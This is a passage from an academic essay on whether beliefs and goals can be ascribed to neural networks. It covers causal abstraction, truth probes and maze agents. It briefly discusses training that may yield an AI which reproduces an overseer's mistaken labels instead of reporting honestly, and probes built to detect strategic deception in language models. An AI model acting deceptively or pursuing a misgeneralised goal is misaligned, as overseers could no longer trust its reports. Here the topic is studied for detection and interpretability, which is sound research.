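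For the two types who already had good blood pressure, nothing has changed, and B cures one more of the five types than A does. No data show how either treatment works on the other three types once their blood pressure is good. The AI's model may imply that all three would respond only to A. The AI would then expect A to cure 80% of patients and B to cure 40%, and it would choose A. Or its model may imply that B would cure two of the three and A none, which gives overall cure rates of 80% for B and 20% for A. Both models are consistent with all the observations from training.

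The observer here knows the AI's goal and knows that the AI is competent and right about everything it has encountered, but can tell only that the AI's own estimate of B's advantage lies somewhere between −0.4 and +0.8. To predict the AI's choice, the observer would need B's lead among patients with good blood pressure (0.2, as a share of all patients) to be larger than the share of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes (0.6). If the drug had changed only one patient in ten, the same lead would have ruled out A. Bellot and colleagues prove a condition of this kind for any such intervention. The condition is exact, in that whenever it does not rule out a decision, some model that fits the data would lead the agent to choose that decision.

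Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI is really maximising something that accompanies, say, at least 90% of the patient's recoveries, the lower limit drops from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer and the AI know that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, past behaviour puts no limit on which treatment the AI prefers. Observing the AI in several environments or knowing the causal structure of the situation can narrow the range again.

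The same analysis applies to beliefs that the agent's choices never test. For example, we might say an AI considers its decision about a person fair if it believes that person would have done just as well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that no data on the AI's behaviour can establish whether it believes this, because the same behaviour is compatible with any outcome its model assigns to that person in the imagined case.

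An observer who has only an agent's behaviour to go on may ascribe the right goal and still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment, because the observer may not be able to infer from its past behaviour the beliefs on which its choice there depends. Trained networks may be more predictable than the medical AI, since training may favour some models of the world over others that fit equally well. Leaving goals and beliefs out of the explanation would not solve the problem, because we would have no more reason to expect a rule that merely summarised the AI's past prescriptions to hold in the new clinic.

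### Goals that training cannot separate

The medical example assumed that the observer knew the goal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider what happens when training leaves the goal open. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check, but they also prove a lemma about goals in general.

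A training environment is *ambiguous* between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. Suppose that, outside such an environment, pursuing one goal gives very bad results by the standard of the other. Suppose also that the training method has no bias among agents that perform perfectly in training, so it might produce any of them. According to the lemma, the method may then produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new circumstances. This is because an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere still performs perfectly in training, so it is one of the agents the method might produce.

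Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that labels pieces of computer code as correct or faulty. A human engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are right. The AI could learn to give the correct label, or to give the label that the engineer would give. The two labels are the same until the AI meets a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues conclude that if the training method doesn't favour either goal, training on feedback can't guarantee an honest agent, even when the feedback contains no mistakes. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the AI can learn, every agent that performs perfectly in training will reproduce the engineer's judgement, including the mistakes.

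The lemma is sound, but it shows only what may happen, without giving a probability, and it depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Actual training methods have strong biases, as Brown and Young's agents did towards crosses. If training did not distinguish between two goals, ascribing one of them to the network requires other evidence, such as the biases of the training method or tests in new situations.

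The maze remedy would not work in the code example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a reliable reward is available in the mazes that separate the two goals, which is easy to arrange for a mouse and a piece of cheese. The engineer cannot label the subtle faults correctly, so adding them to the training set would not teach the AI to find them.

### A robot arm and the familiar task

So far, the alternative to explaining a network's behaviour by the intended goal has usually been to explain it by another goal. In some cases, an explanation without any such goal predicts better. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that control a robot arm. Each network receives camera images and a written instruction, and has learned to output movements by imitating demonstrations. An obvious intentional explanation is that the network wants to follow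 the instruction.

Ordinary tests support the explanation that a network called π0.5 follows instructions. It succeeded in 92% to 99% of trials on four sets of simulated tasks, and rewording the instructions made almost no difference. But a reworded instruction calls for the same movement as before, so rewording can't distinguish a network that follows instructions from one that has only linked each instruction to a movement. The success rate fell to between 9% and 47% when the experimenters swapped the positions of objects, and to between 11% and 53% when they asked for a new target.

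To learn what the network did instead, Chen and colleagues ran 381 trials with altered instructions or scenes and labelled the behaviour in each.

| What π0.5 did | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the original task | 200 | 52% |
| Carried out another task from the demonstrations | 59 | 15% |
| Combined parts of familiar tasks | 5 | 1% |
| Did what the change required, or nearly | 101 | 27% |
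| Did nothing coherent | 16 | 4% |

The network followed some familiar behaviour in 69% of the trials. The figure rises to 87% of 291 trials if we exclude two kinds of trial in which the familiar behaviour could still have been acceptable. A second network, GR00T-N1.7, followed familiar behaviour in 73% of the same trials and the changed requirement in 14%. The labels depend on human judgement, but a second person who labelled 117 of the trials agreed with the first about 91% of the time on whether the behaviour was familiar or correct.

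In one example, the instruction asked for a plate on the cabinet instead of a bowl, but the arm took hold of the bowl cleanly and put it there. When the experimenters changed several parts of an instruction at once, the arm carried out a different task from the demonstrations in 21 of 30 trials. A network that simply ignored instructions would have stuck to the original task every time. The network also doesn't blindly repeat stored movements, since it adjusted and completed the task correctly in 25 of 30 trials when the experimenters moved the target by 10 centimetres.

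The best explanation is that the instruction selects a familiar task and the camera images guide the arm through it. In a further test, the experimenters kept the instruction the same, put a different object where the named one used to be, and moved that object by 10 centimetres. If the arm's goal were to reach the named object, it should have gone to wherever that object now was. In all nine trials, it went to the wrong object and followed it to its new position.

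By Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, "it wants to do what the instruction asks" does badly because it fails under most of the interventions for which it predicts a change in behaviour. The rival explanation holds under more of them. It is still incomplete, since it doesn't predict which familiar task a new instruction will select, and Chen and colleagues use "retrieval-like" only for the observed match to a demonstration, not for a mechanism. The rival explanation is also compatible with a narrower intentional one, since an arm that follows an object around and corrects its grip behaves very much as if it wants that object. The trials count against the claim that the arm chose the object because of what the instruction asked for.

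Chen and colleagues trace the failure to the demonstrations, in which each instruction nearly always came with the same sort of movement. A network that merely linked the instruction to the movement could therefore imitate the demonstrations as well as one that understood the request. Friedl and colleagues describe this kind of ambiguity. More of the same data did not remove it. With anywhere from a quarter to all of the original demonstrations, success on the swapped and new-target tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the original tasks.

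Adding demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes helped much more, provided that the scenes looked different enough for the network to tell which movement was needed. In tests on a real robot arm with objects in new positions, the number of successful trials rose from 3 to 35 out of 40, with 400 demonstrations used for training both times.

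## Checking for the ascribed belief or goal inside the network

The trials with the robot arm showed what the network did when the experimenters changed an instruction or a scene, but not how it computed the movements. Behaviour alone can't show this, because two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) applies this point to LIME, the method that showed a classifier was using snow in the background to identify wolves. LIME uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so it gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave the same way.

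A representationalist, who thinks of a belief as a state inside the believer, therefore needs to look inside the network. An interpretationist also has a reason to look, since the network's inner workings might help predict its behaviour in untested circumstances. Researchers can record every activation in a network and set it to any value, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The hard part is deciding which activations, if any, amount to a belief or a goal.

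### Matching a simple model to a network

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask when a system carries out a given computation. Their answer uses *causal models*, which consist of variables, the values they can take, and a rule for each variable that determines its value from the values of others.

Their main example is a circuit for a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. The circuit has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. Variable B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if they aren't, and B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

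A neural network is also a causal model, with one variable for each of its units (the places where it computes a number). To compare it with a simpler model, researchers often use an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on one input but set some of its units to the values those units would have had on a different input. They then make the matching change in the simpler model and check whether the two outputs agree.

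The simple model is a *constructive abstraction* of the network if each of its variables corresponds to a separate group of units, a rule converts those units' values into a value of the variable, and interventions on the variable have the same effect as the matching interventions on the units. Some units may not correspond to any variable in the simple model.

### A network that compares two pairs

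Geiger and colleagues wrote the weights of a small network by hand so that the circuit would be a constructive abstraction of it. It simplifies a larger network in *Causal Abstraction*. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and outputs zero if the total is negative. The first layer takes the four inputs and computes:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)
h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

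So h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference within the first pair, and h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference within the second. The next layer compares the two differences and also passes each of them on:

k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)
k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
k₃ = h₁ + h₂
k₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output is y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄). A value of 0 means the pairs show the same relation, and a positive value means they don't.

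| Input | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | different relations |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | same relation |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | same relation |

If the inputs are only 0 and 1, k₁ and k₂ are enough. The terms with −0.99 matter for other values, such as when the objects differ by 1 in one pair and by 0.5 in the other. The network should then classify the relations as the same, since the objects differ in both pairs.

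We match the circuit to the network by pairing B₁ with h₁ and h₂, and B₂ with h₃ and h₄. Each variable is 1 if its two units are equal. We then run the network on (1, 1, 0, 1), but give h₃ and h₄ their values from (1, 1, 0, 0), which are both 0. The output drops from 0.01 to 0, so the answer changes to "same relation". In the circuit, the matching change sets B₂ to 1, and C changes from 0 to 1. The 16 possible inputs give 16 × 16 = 256 such swaps for B₂, and the network and the circuit agree on all of them.

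The circuit and the network don't agree under every intervention. If someone sets both h₃ and h₄ to 1 while the first pair matches, the two units are equal, so the circuit predicts "same relation". But y is then 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network outputs "different relations". No input makes both units 1, and Geiger and colleagues limit constructive abstraction to values that some input produces. So an explanation of a network's inner workings has a limited reach too, and this one covers only states that some input produces.

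The same test could apply to the agent in the corridor. If it heads for the cheese, its network should contain something that corresponds to the side the cheese is on. If an experimenter copies the relevant activations from a run with the cheese on the left into a run with the cheese on the right, the agent should step left.

### Information that no single unit holds

Units in trained networks rarely store one variable each. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, takes the representations in a deep network to be patterns of activation across a whole layer, not the activity of single units. *Causal Abstraction* gives a simple case in which two units store two inputs along axes rotated by 20 degrees. Inputs of 1 and 0 give unit values of about 0.94 and −0.34, and inputs of 0 and 1 give about 0.34 and 0.94. Neither unit alone stores either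 input, but rotating the axes back recovers both.

Turning the axes is an example of a *translation*, a redescription of the network in new variables that loses no information. Geiger and colleagues say that a network *implements* an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. They leave open which translations to allow.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a search for such translations in a network trained on the task with two pairs. The search adjusts a rotation of a layer until interchange interventions give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. At best, the network's outputs matched the two-comparison algorithm's predictions in 99% of interventions. For a rival algorithm that starts by copying the first object, the match stayed near 50%, about chance. Geiger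 and colleagues report that, without a rotation, researchers could not find the algorithm by grouping the network's units.

### What makes part of a network a representation

Geiger and colleagues ask when a part of a network that behaves like a variable also represents something. They use three criteria from earlier work by Harding. A state represents a property, in a given task, if:

- it carries information about the property;
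- the system uses that information to perform the task;
- it can misrepresent the property.

Suppose that the third and fourth inputs stand for two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. In the circuit, B₂ carries information about whether the two expressions match. The circuit uses this information, because C depends on B₂. It is also possible for B₂ to misrepresent the faces. If both are smiling and an experimenter sets B₂ to 0, then B₂ wrongly indicates a mismatch, and the circuit gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the units h₃ and h₄ inherit this content from B₂, so that together they represent whether the expressions match. (Other philosophers, including Frances Egan, regard such content as a gloss that the researcher adds.)

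The third criterion matters a great deal for belief because beliefs can be wrong. In the example, an experimenter caused the error. It is harder to say what counts as an error when a network makes it by itself. A network might match the circuit except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. We would naturally say that it misrepresents that pair, but someone could draw another circuit whose rule for B₂ includes this exception. The new circuit fits the network perfectly, and under it the network has made no mistake.

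Misrepresentation therefore seems to require a reason to prefer the simpler circuit even though it is less accurate. Geiger and colleagues mention two possible reasons: a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, or simpler algorithms may usually predict better. Anyone who ascribes a false belief to a network needs a reason of this kind, because the network's behaviour can always be described exactly by rules that it followed without error.

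### Finding any algorithm in any network

Translations help researchers find algorithms in trained networks, but they can make it too easy. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the task with two pairs, in which D₁ compares the first pair, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. No part of this circuit compares the second pair separately. Yet the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so a translation can define B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂" and turn the second circuit into the first. Researchers can also intervene on B₂, but this is awkward because setting it to 1 requires replacing the rule for D₂ with one that considers only the first pair.

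Hilary Putnam and John Searle similarly complained decades ago that loose definitions of computation let almost any object count as performing almost any computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a version of this claim for neural networks. They show that, for any algorithm that solves a task, some translation makes the algorithm an abstraction of any network that also solves the task and has room for the algorithm's variables. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do, that every layer responds differently to different inputs, and that, for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activation that leads to it.

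The assumptions suggest why. If a layer responds differently to every input, a complicated enough translation can recover the input from the activations and calculate any variable the algorithm needs. If an experimenter then changes that variable, the translation can look up activations that produce the required output.

Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". They looked for an algorithm that first identifies the repeated name, then outputs the other one. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using translations that were themselves small neural networks. Models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly before any training, when their weights were still random.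 The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of its training, but the most complex translation gave an almost perfect match at every stage.

A model with random weights has not learned to tell who received the mango, so the translation must be identifying the recipient. Smolin and Wilder avoided a similar danger by requiring a simple link between a belief and the decisions it predicts.

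Researchers can similarly allow only *linear* translations, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the best linear translation approached a perfect match only after full training, and its success followed much the same course as the model's performance. We would hope to see this pattern if the test detects an algorithm the model has learned.

However, networks may store some information in other ways. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that encode a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's length. They knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but a ban on non-linear translations would still rest on an assumption about the network. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers who restrict the translations may miss an algorithm that the network implements,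 while those who allow any translation may find algorithms that it doesn't implement.

### Whether the appeal to prediction is circular

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that some translation reveals in it, because each translation shows how someone could in principle control the network. But they deny that every such claim explains much. People usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and they should choose the abstraction that helps them do so.

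Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she uses the first circuit, she should be able to judge a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows without more practice, because she only needs to feed the arrows into a comparison she already makes. The second circuit gives much less reason to expect this, because it has no separate comparison for the second pair. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that applied the idea to language models, using only linear translations. Locating the relevant variables inside a model helped predict its behaviour on variants of a task where other methods could fail. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant gives the price in Turkish lira.

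This answer looks circular when used to defend intentional explanation, because that defence already rests on how widely the explanation holds. If a sceptic asks whether the belief is really inside the network, and researchers choose the translation that makes the ascription hold most widely, they seem to be offering the same evidence again.

Researchers can settle on a translation using one set of inputs and then test it on inputs of a different kind, where it may fail. This avoids the circularity of requiring it only to fit behaviour they had already observed. They can also test it in a way that observing ordinary behaviour cannot, by swapping activations. This changes only the supposed belief, whereas moving the cheese changes the network's input. In the corridor, the explanation "it goes right" predicts that the swap will have no effect.

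The new inputs need to differ in kind from the examples used to fit the translation. Sutter and colleagues scored their translations on examples they had held out from fitting, and the translations for untrained networks still succeeded. A translation can therefore handle another sentence about two people and a gift without revealing anything the network has learned. An explanation that has already received credit for predicting the agent's steps also gets no additional support from a translation that researchers selected to reproduce those steps. It has to predict something else, such as the effect of a swap.

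Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose counting an explanation as faithful if it gives the right output and each of its intermediate steps closely matches the network's activations at the corresponding layer. They also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation to be faithful to. Their standard doesn't mention prediction, and it would avoid the circle if researchers could recognise a match without first choosing a translation. The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest that researchers can't do this unless they already know something about how the network encodes information.

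### Probes for truth

A simpler method is to look for a sign that a language model takes a statement to be true. Researchers record the model's activations while it reads statements labelled true or false. They train a *probe*, usually a small classifier, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about truth, which is Harding's first criterion. That alone doesn't show that the model uses the information. Sutter and colleagues add that a complex probe may memorise its examples, so the choice of probe raises the same problem as the choice of translation.

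Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined two early methods of building probes to detect what a model believes. They found that probes that worked on plain statements did badly on statements containing "not". If a model believes that Paris is in France, a probe that detects its beliefs should classify "Paris is not in France" as false. These probes had probably learned some feature that merely accompanied truth in their training sentences.

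Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found one direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation, and a second along which true and false statements swap sides when they are negated. Training a probe only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two directions, so the probe may fail on negated statements. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to isolate the first direction.

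By 2025, probes could detect some kinds of deception in more realistic settings. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a probe's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. The probe then detected 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests, but they still judged it too unreliable to be a robust defence. These figures also depend on which responses the researchers labelled deceptive, and Smith and colleagues have explained how hard it is to label responses correctly.

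### Goals inside trained agents

For goals, the clearest evidence comes from small agents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese near one corner of a maze. They found eleven groups of activations that tracked the cheese's position. They could partly control where the mouse went by altering these activations, without moving the cheese or retraining the network. This shows that the network uses these activations to choose its moves, which a probe alone cannot show.

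It is less clear that they altered a goal. The activations recorded where the cheese was, so changing them might have given the mouse a false belief about the cheese's position and left its desire for cheese unchanged. To alter the goal, an experimenter would have to leave the record of the cheese's position intact and make the mouse head for something else. Mini and colleagues also concluded that the mouse had several context-dependent goals and that the network stored the target in more than one place, so "it wants the cheese" was at best part of the explanation.

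Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found something closer to an intention in an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Using simple probes, they could predict from the agent's activations which way it would push the boxes later in the game. When they altered those activations, the agent's behaviour changed to match. Explaining the agent's present move by what it plans to do next therefore describes a step in how the network chooses the move.

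### Activations as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, interpret a network's units more directly in terms of belief. They treat each unit (or neuron) as a reason for or against various propositions. A unit doesn't have to correspond to a single concept, because one reason can support several propositions, as black clouds support both "it will rain" and "the party will move indoors".

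The method starts from a set of situations, such as images of handwritten digits paired with the correct labels. A unit's *reasons vector* lists its activation in every situation. To work out what the unit supports, begin with a probability for each situation, multiply each probability by e raised to the unit's activation there, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The strength with which the unit speaks for a proposition is then:

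strength = ½ × ln(new odds of the proposition ÷ old odds)

In a simple example, two of four equally likely images show a 3. If a unit has an activation of 2 on both 3s and 0 on the other images, the odds that the image shows a 3 rise from 1 to e², so the unit supports "this is a 3" with strength 1. Hornischer and Leitgeb's illustrative strength of 2.36 would multiply the odds by about 112.

They tested the method on a network that recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. For each digit, they took images of that digit and found the 20 units in one layer that counted most strongly against it. They then pushed the activations of those units far in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network always changed its answer. In a harder test, they took images of other digits and altered the 20 units that counted most strongly for the chosen digit. The test succeeded only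 if the network then gave that digit as its answer. This worked about 60% of the time for most digits, but not for 3, 4 and 9. The harder test is better evidence that the units have the roles the method assigns to them, since a large enough disturbance to any 20 units might spoil a correct answer.

The strengths depend on the situations the researcher chooses. If every wolf in the set stands in snow and no husky does, a unit that responds to snow will support "this is a wolf" exactly as strongly as "there is snow". The method therefore doesn't remove the underdetermination that affects explanations of behaviour, though it helps to show which units are worth altering. It also deals only with reasons for belief, so it can't reveal a network's goals.

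### The world or people's descriptions of it

The conference abstract *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* discusses whether the states of some networks represent the world at all. On the leading theories, an internal representation is causally connected to the things it represents, and it has the function of carrying information about them because natural selection or a similar process favoured it for doing so. Most of the networks in question have no direct contact with the world and learn from texts and photographs that people have made, so they may represent only how people represent things. It is also unclear whether their training is the kind of selection that could give their states the function of carrying information about the world.

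The abstract discusses three responses. It describes applying the existing theories unchanged as unpromising. Adapting them is more plausible, but someone would have to show that contact with the world through human texts and pictures is enough. A completely new theory for artificial networks might turn out to be an adapted version of the old ones, or it might undermine the use of cognitive science methods to study networks.

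Having only indirect contact with something doesn't by itself rule out having beliefs about it. Most people know about Antarctica only from texts and photographs, and their beliefs are still about Antarctica. However, they can connect what they read to direct experience of ice and cold, which a language model trained only on text doesn't have.

Part of the doubt can be tested, because people's descriptions are sometimes wrong, as the engineer's labels could be in Friedl and colleagues' example. If a probe responds to popular misconceptions the same way it responds to facts, it is probably detecting what people tend to say. The doubt hardly applies to the agent in the corridor or the mouse in the maze, because their inputs come directly from the surroundings they act in.

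## The comparison with facts that mathematics explains

It is hard to find out whether a network contains a certain belief, because a flexible enough translation can find almost any algorithm in it. A defender of intentional explanation might therefore ask whether a good explanation has to mention anything inside the network at all. Physics seems to offer examples of explanations that cite a mathematical structure and leave the causes out. The argument from them runs:

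1. A mathematical structure can explain a physical fact without citing the causes that produced it.
2. Beliefs and goals, together with the actions they recommend, also form an abstract structure, and the behaviour of some networks fits it.
3. Therefore beliefs and goals can explain a network's behaviour without citing its weights.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because a structure can fit a fact without explaining it. The physical examples show what more it takes.

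### Strawberries and bridges

*What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange 2013) begins with a mother who has 23 strawberries and three children. She tries to give each child the same number without cutting any. However patient she is and whatever method she uses, she fails, because seven each would leave two over and eight each would take 24.

A second example comes from the philosopher Christopher Pincock. In 1735 the town of Königsberg had seven bridges, which joined four areas of land. One area had five bridges and the others had three each. No one had managed a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once, and the mathematician Leonhard Euler showed why. Whenever a walker passes through an area, she arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so she uses its bridges in pairs. If she is to cross every bridge exactly once, only the areas where she starts and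 finishes can have an odd number of bridges. All four areas had an odd number, so the walk was impossible.

Pincock calls this an *abstract explanation* because it appeals mainly to formal relations within a physical system, here the pattern of connections between areas of land. It leaves out what the bridges were made of and who tried to cross them.

### What causes could not guarantee

Lange calls such explanations *distinctively mathematical*. He holds that they can mention causes. On most accounts of causation, including Woodward's, the number of strawberries is a cause of the mother's failure, since she would have succeeded with 24. The explanation differs from others by showing that her failure was inevitable in a stronger sense than any law about causes could make it, because 23 would not divide evenly by three even if the laws of nature were different.

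The question also assumes some facts, such as that the bridges stay up. A walk would not count as a solution if a bridge collapsed before the walker reached it, so the explanation doesn't have to include why the bridges stayed up.

Lange's most elaborate example is a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the weight of another. He asks why it has at least four positions in which it can stay at rest. A physicist could answer by calculating the forces on each weight. But two angles fix the pendulum's position, and each angle goes round a circle, so the possible positions correspond to points on the surface of a doughnut. Suppose we distort this surface until the height of each point equals the pendulum's potential energy there. The pendulum can rest wherever the surface is level, which happens at peaks, low points and saddle points (shaped like mountain passes). For any such surface,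 a theorem gives:

low points − saddle points + peaks = 0

There must be at least one low point and one peak, so there are at least two saddle points and at least four resting positions. The answer is the same if the weights are lopsided or springs pull on them. The explanation uses Newton's second law, but Lange regards this law as more necessary than the laws of particular forces, because it would still have held if gravity had been different.

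Two double pendulums of very different construction each have at least four resting positions. Calculating the forces in each pendulum separately would show this, but would make the agreement look like a coincidence. The argument about networks is more persuasive if it makes a similar comparison. Suppose two networks with quite different weights both steer an agent to the cheese in every situation. Tracing each computation separately also makes the agreement look like a coincidence, whereas the explanation "they both want the cheese" cites something the networks have in common.

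### Leaving out detail

Lange denies that leaving out detail is enough to make an explanation non-causal. He discusses examples from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, whose account of *program explanation* is a much closer match for explanations by belief. A square peg with sides of length L won't go through a round hole of diameter L. Forces between particular molecules stop the peg, but we explain the failure by the peg's squareness, which ensures that some such forces will stop it. Similarly, we can say that a flask cracked because the water in it was boiling, without identifying the molecule that started the crack. For Lange, these are ordinary causal explanations that describe the causes in general terms.

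A goal might work in this way too, by ensuring that the network has some pattern of activations that produces a step towards the cheese, whichever pattern that is. This modest claim doesn't need any comparison with arithmetic, but it is empirical, so somebody has to show that the goal does ensure this.

In some cases physicists can prove that details don't matter. As the temperature T of a liquid in equilibrium with its vapour rises towards a critical value T꜀, the difference in density between the liquid and the vapour shrinks to zero. Close to T꜀, the difference is proportional to (T꜀ − T) raised to a power of about 0.33. The power is the same for fluids with very different molecules, and the magnetisation of some magnets follows the same rule. Physicists call this *universality*.

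They explain it with a calculation that replaces each small group of neighbouring particles with a single averaged unit and works out how the averaged units affect one another. Repeating this step shrinks the effects of most details of the original forces towards zero. The number of dimensions, the range of the forces and the symmetry of the system still matter, and they determine the power.

Sums of random numbers are a simpler case and easy to check. The total of many independent throws of a lopsided die follows a nearly symmetrical bell curve. Statisticians measure lopsidedness by *skewness*, and the skewness of the total of n throws is that of one throw divided by √n, so after 100 throws a tenth is left. The derivation shows that the die's lopsidedness stops mattering and how quickly. It also shows the condition for this, which is that the throws are independent. If they influence one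 another, the result can fail.

The philosopher Robert Batterman holds that such systematic discarding of detail is what makes mathematical explanations non-causal, but Lange disagrees. For the argument about networks, their disagreement matters less than the fact that physicists derived which details to discard.

### Networks as mathematical objects

A trained network may seem an even better candidate for mathematical explanation than a bridge, because it is a mathematical function. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) asks what this implies for explainable AI, and he comes close to the argument from physics. In 2022 he defined explanation using Woodward's causal framework, but he now argues that machine-learning models, strictly speaking, contain no causes. People who want to explain a model usually want to understand the function it computes. A model is also software,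 which Buijsman takes to be an abstract specification that many machines can carry out, and the causes belong to the machine that runs it.

Most tools for explaining models still work after this change. A model's output still depends on its input, and the function it computes still depends on the training data. Buijsman argues that this dependence meets all of Woodward's conditions for an intervention except that it be causal. We can therefore still ask what the output would have been for a different input.

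Without causes, however, it is harder to say which of two facts explains the other. We explain the refusal of a loan by the applicant's income and never the reverse, even though one can also reason from output to input, since some tools calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output. Buijsman argues that the input explains the output because any machine that runs the model must process the input before it reaches an output.

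He also finds explanations closer to the strawberries. One of them, based on work by Kleinberg and others, concerns three tests of fairness: a classifier should flag the same share of each group, detect the same share of true cases in each, and correctly clear the same share of the rest. Suppose 50% of women and 20% of men carry a disease, and a network detects 80% of carriers and clears 90% of non-carriers in both groups. It then flags 45% of women and 24% of men. In general:

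gap in share flagged = gap in share of carriers × (share detected + share cleared − 1)

If the disease is more common in one group, the gap can be zero only if the network flags carriers and non-carriers equally often, which would make it useless. This explains why no useful network passes all three tests. The explanation involves no weights, beliefs or goals, and Buijsman makes no claim about beliefs or goals.

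Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call networks mathematical objects but draw a different conclusion. They point out that people who study the inside of networks mostly run experiments rather than try to prove theorems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want this research to produce explanations that trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, which they contrast with explanations that cite a purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. The fact that a network is a mathematical object is therefore compatible with a causal explanation of it and gives no particular support to an explanation by goals.

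### Where the comparison fails

Lange gives an example of a bad explanation that resembles the good ones. It says that the orbits of planets are elliptical because the distances from each point of an orbit to two fixed points add up to the same total, and any curve with that property is an ellipse. The second part is a mathematical truth, but the first only redescribes the orbit. One could similarly say that the agent in the corridor stepped left because it always takes the step that brings it closer to the cheese, and when the cheese is on the left, a step to the left does so. The mathematics is again correct, but the rest only restates the agent's behaviour.

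A defender could put the goal into the question and ask why an agent *that wants the cheese* stepped left, just as the question about Königsberg takes the layout of the bridges as given. But anyone could count the bridges before anyone tried the walk, whereas it is disputed whether the agent wants the cheese, and most of the evidence that it does is the agent's steps. Checks inside the network by causal abstraction can provide separate evidence, but if a defender relies on them, the explanation depends on causes inside the network after all, and the comparison with strawberries no longer supports it.

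Even if we grant the goal, the step doesn't follow with mathematical necessity. Someone can want cheese, see it on her left and stumble to the right. Smolin and Wilder's formula allows for this because it predicts only how likely a decision is, whereas arithmetic allows no exceptions. We could say that something wants the cheese only if it always takes the best step, but that would turn the explanation into a definition.

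In one sense, the network's output is mathematically necessary, because it follows by arithmetic from the weights and the input, provided the computer works properly. But that necessity depends on the weights, and the argument was supposed to do without them. To match Euler's proof, the argument would have to show that the behaviour follows from the beliefs and goals in every network that has them.

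Euler's proof also shows that the relevant feature of the town is whether each area has an odd or even number of bridges. An area with five bridges is therefore no different from one with three. If the town had removed any one bridge, the two areas that bridge joined would each have had an even number, leaving only two odd areas, and the walk would have been possible. No proof shows that the position of the cheese is the relevant feature for a trained network, so experimenters have to move the cheese and see what happens.

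The comparison with universality is the weakest. "It wants the cheese" leaves out the weights, but that doesn't show that the weights make no difference. Training in the corridor could produce a network that heads for the cheese or one that always goes right, and the starting weights or the design of the network may determine which. If Brown and Young are right that their agents favoured shape because of the type of network, then the type of network partly determines which goal to ascribe, and any explanation of how the network generalises has to include it.

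### Theorems about capable agents

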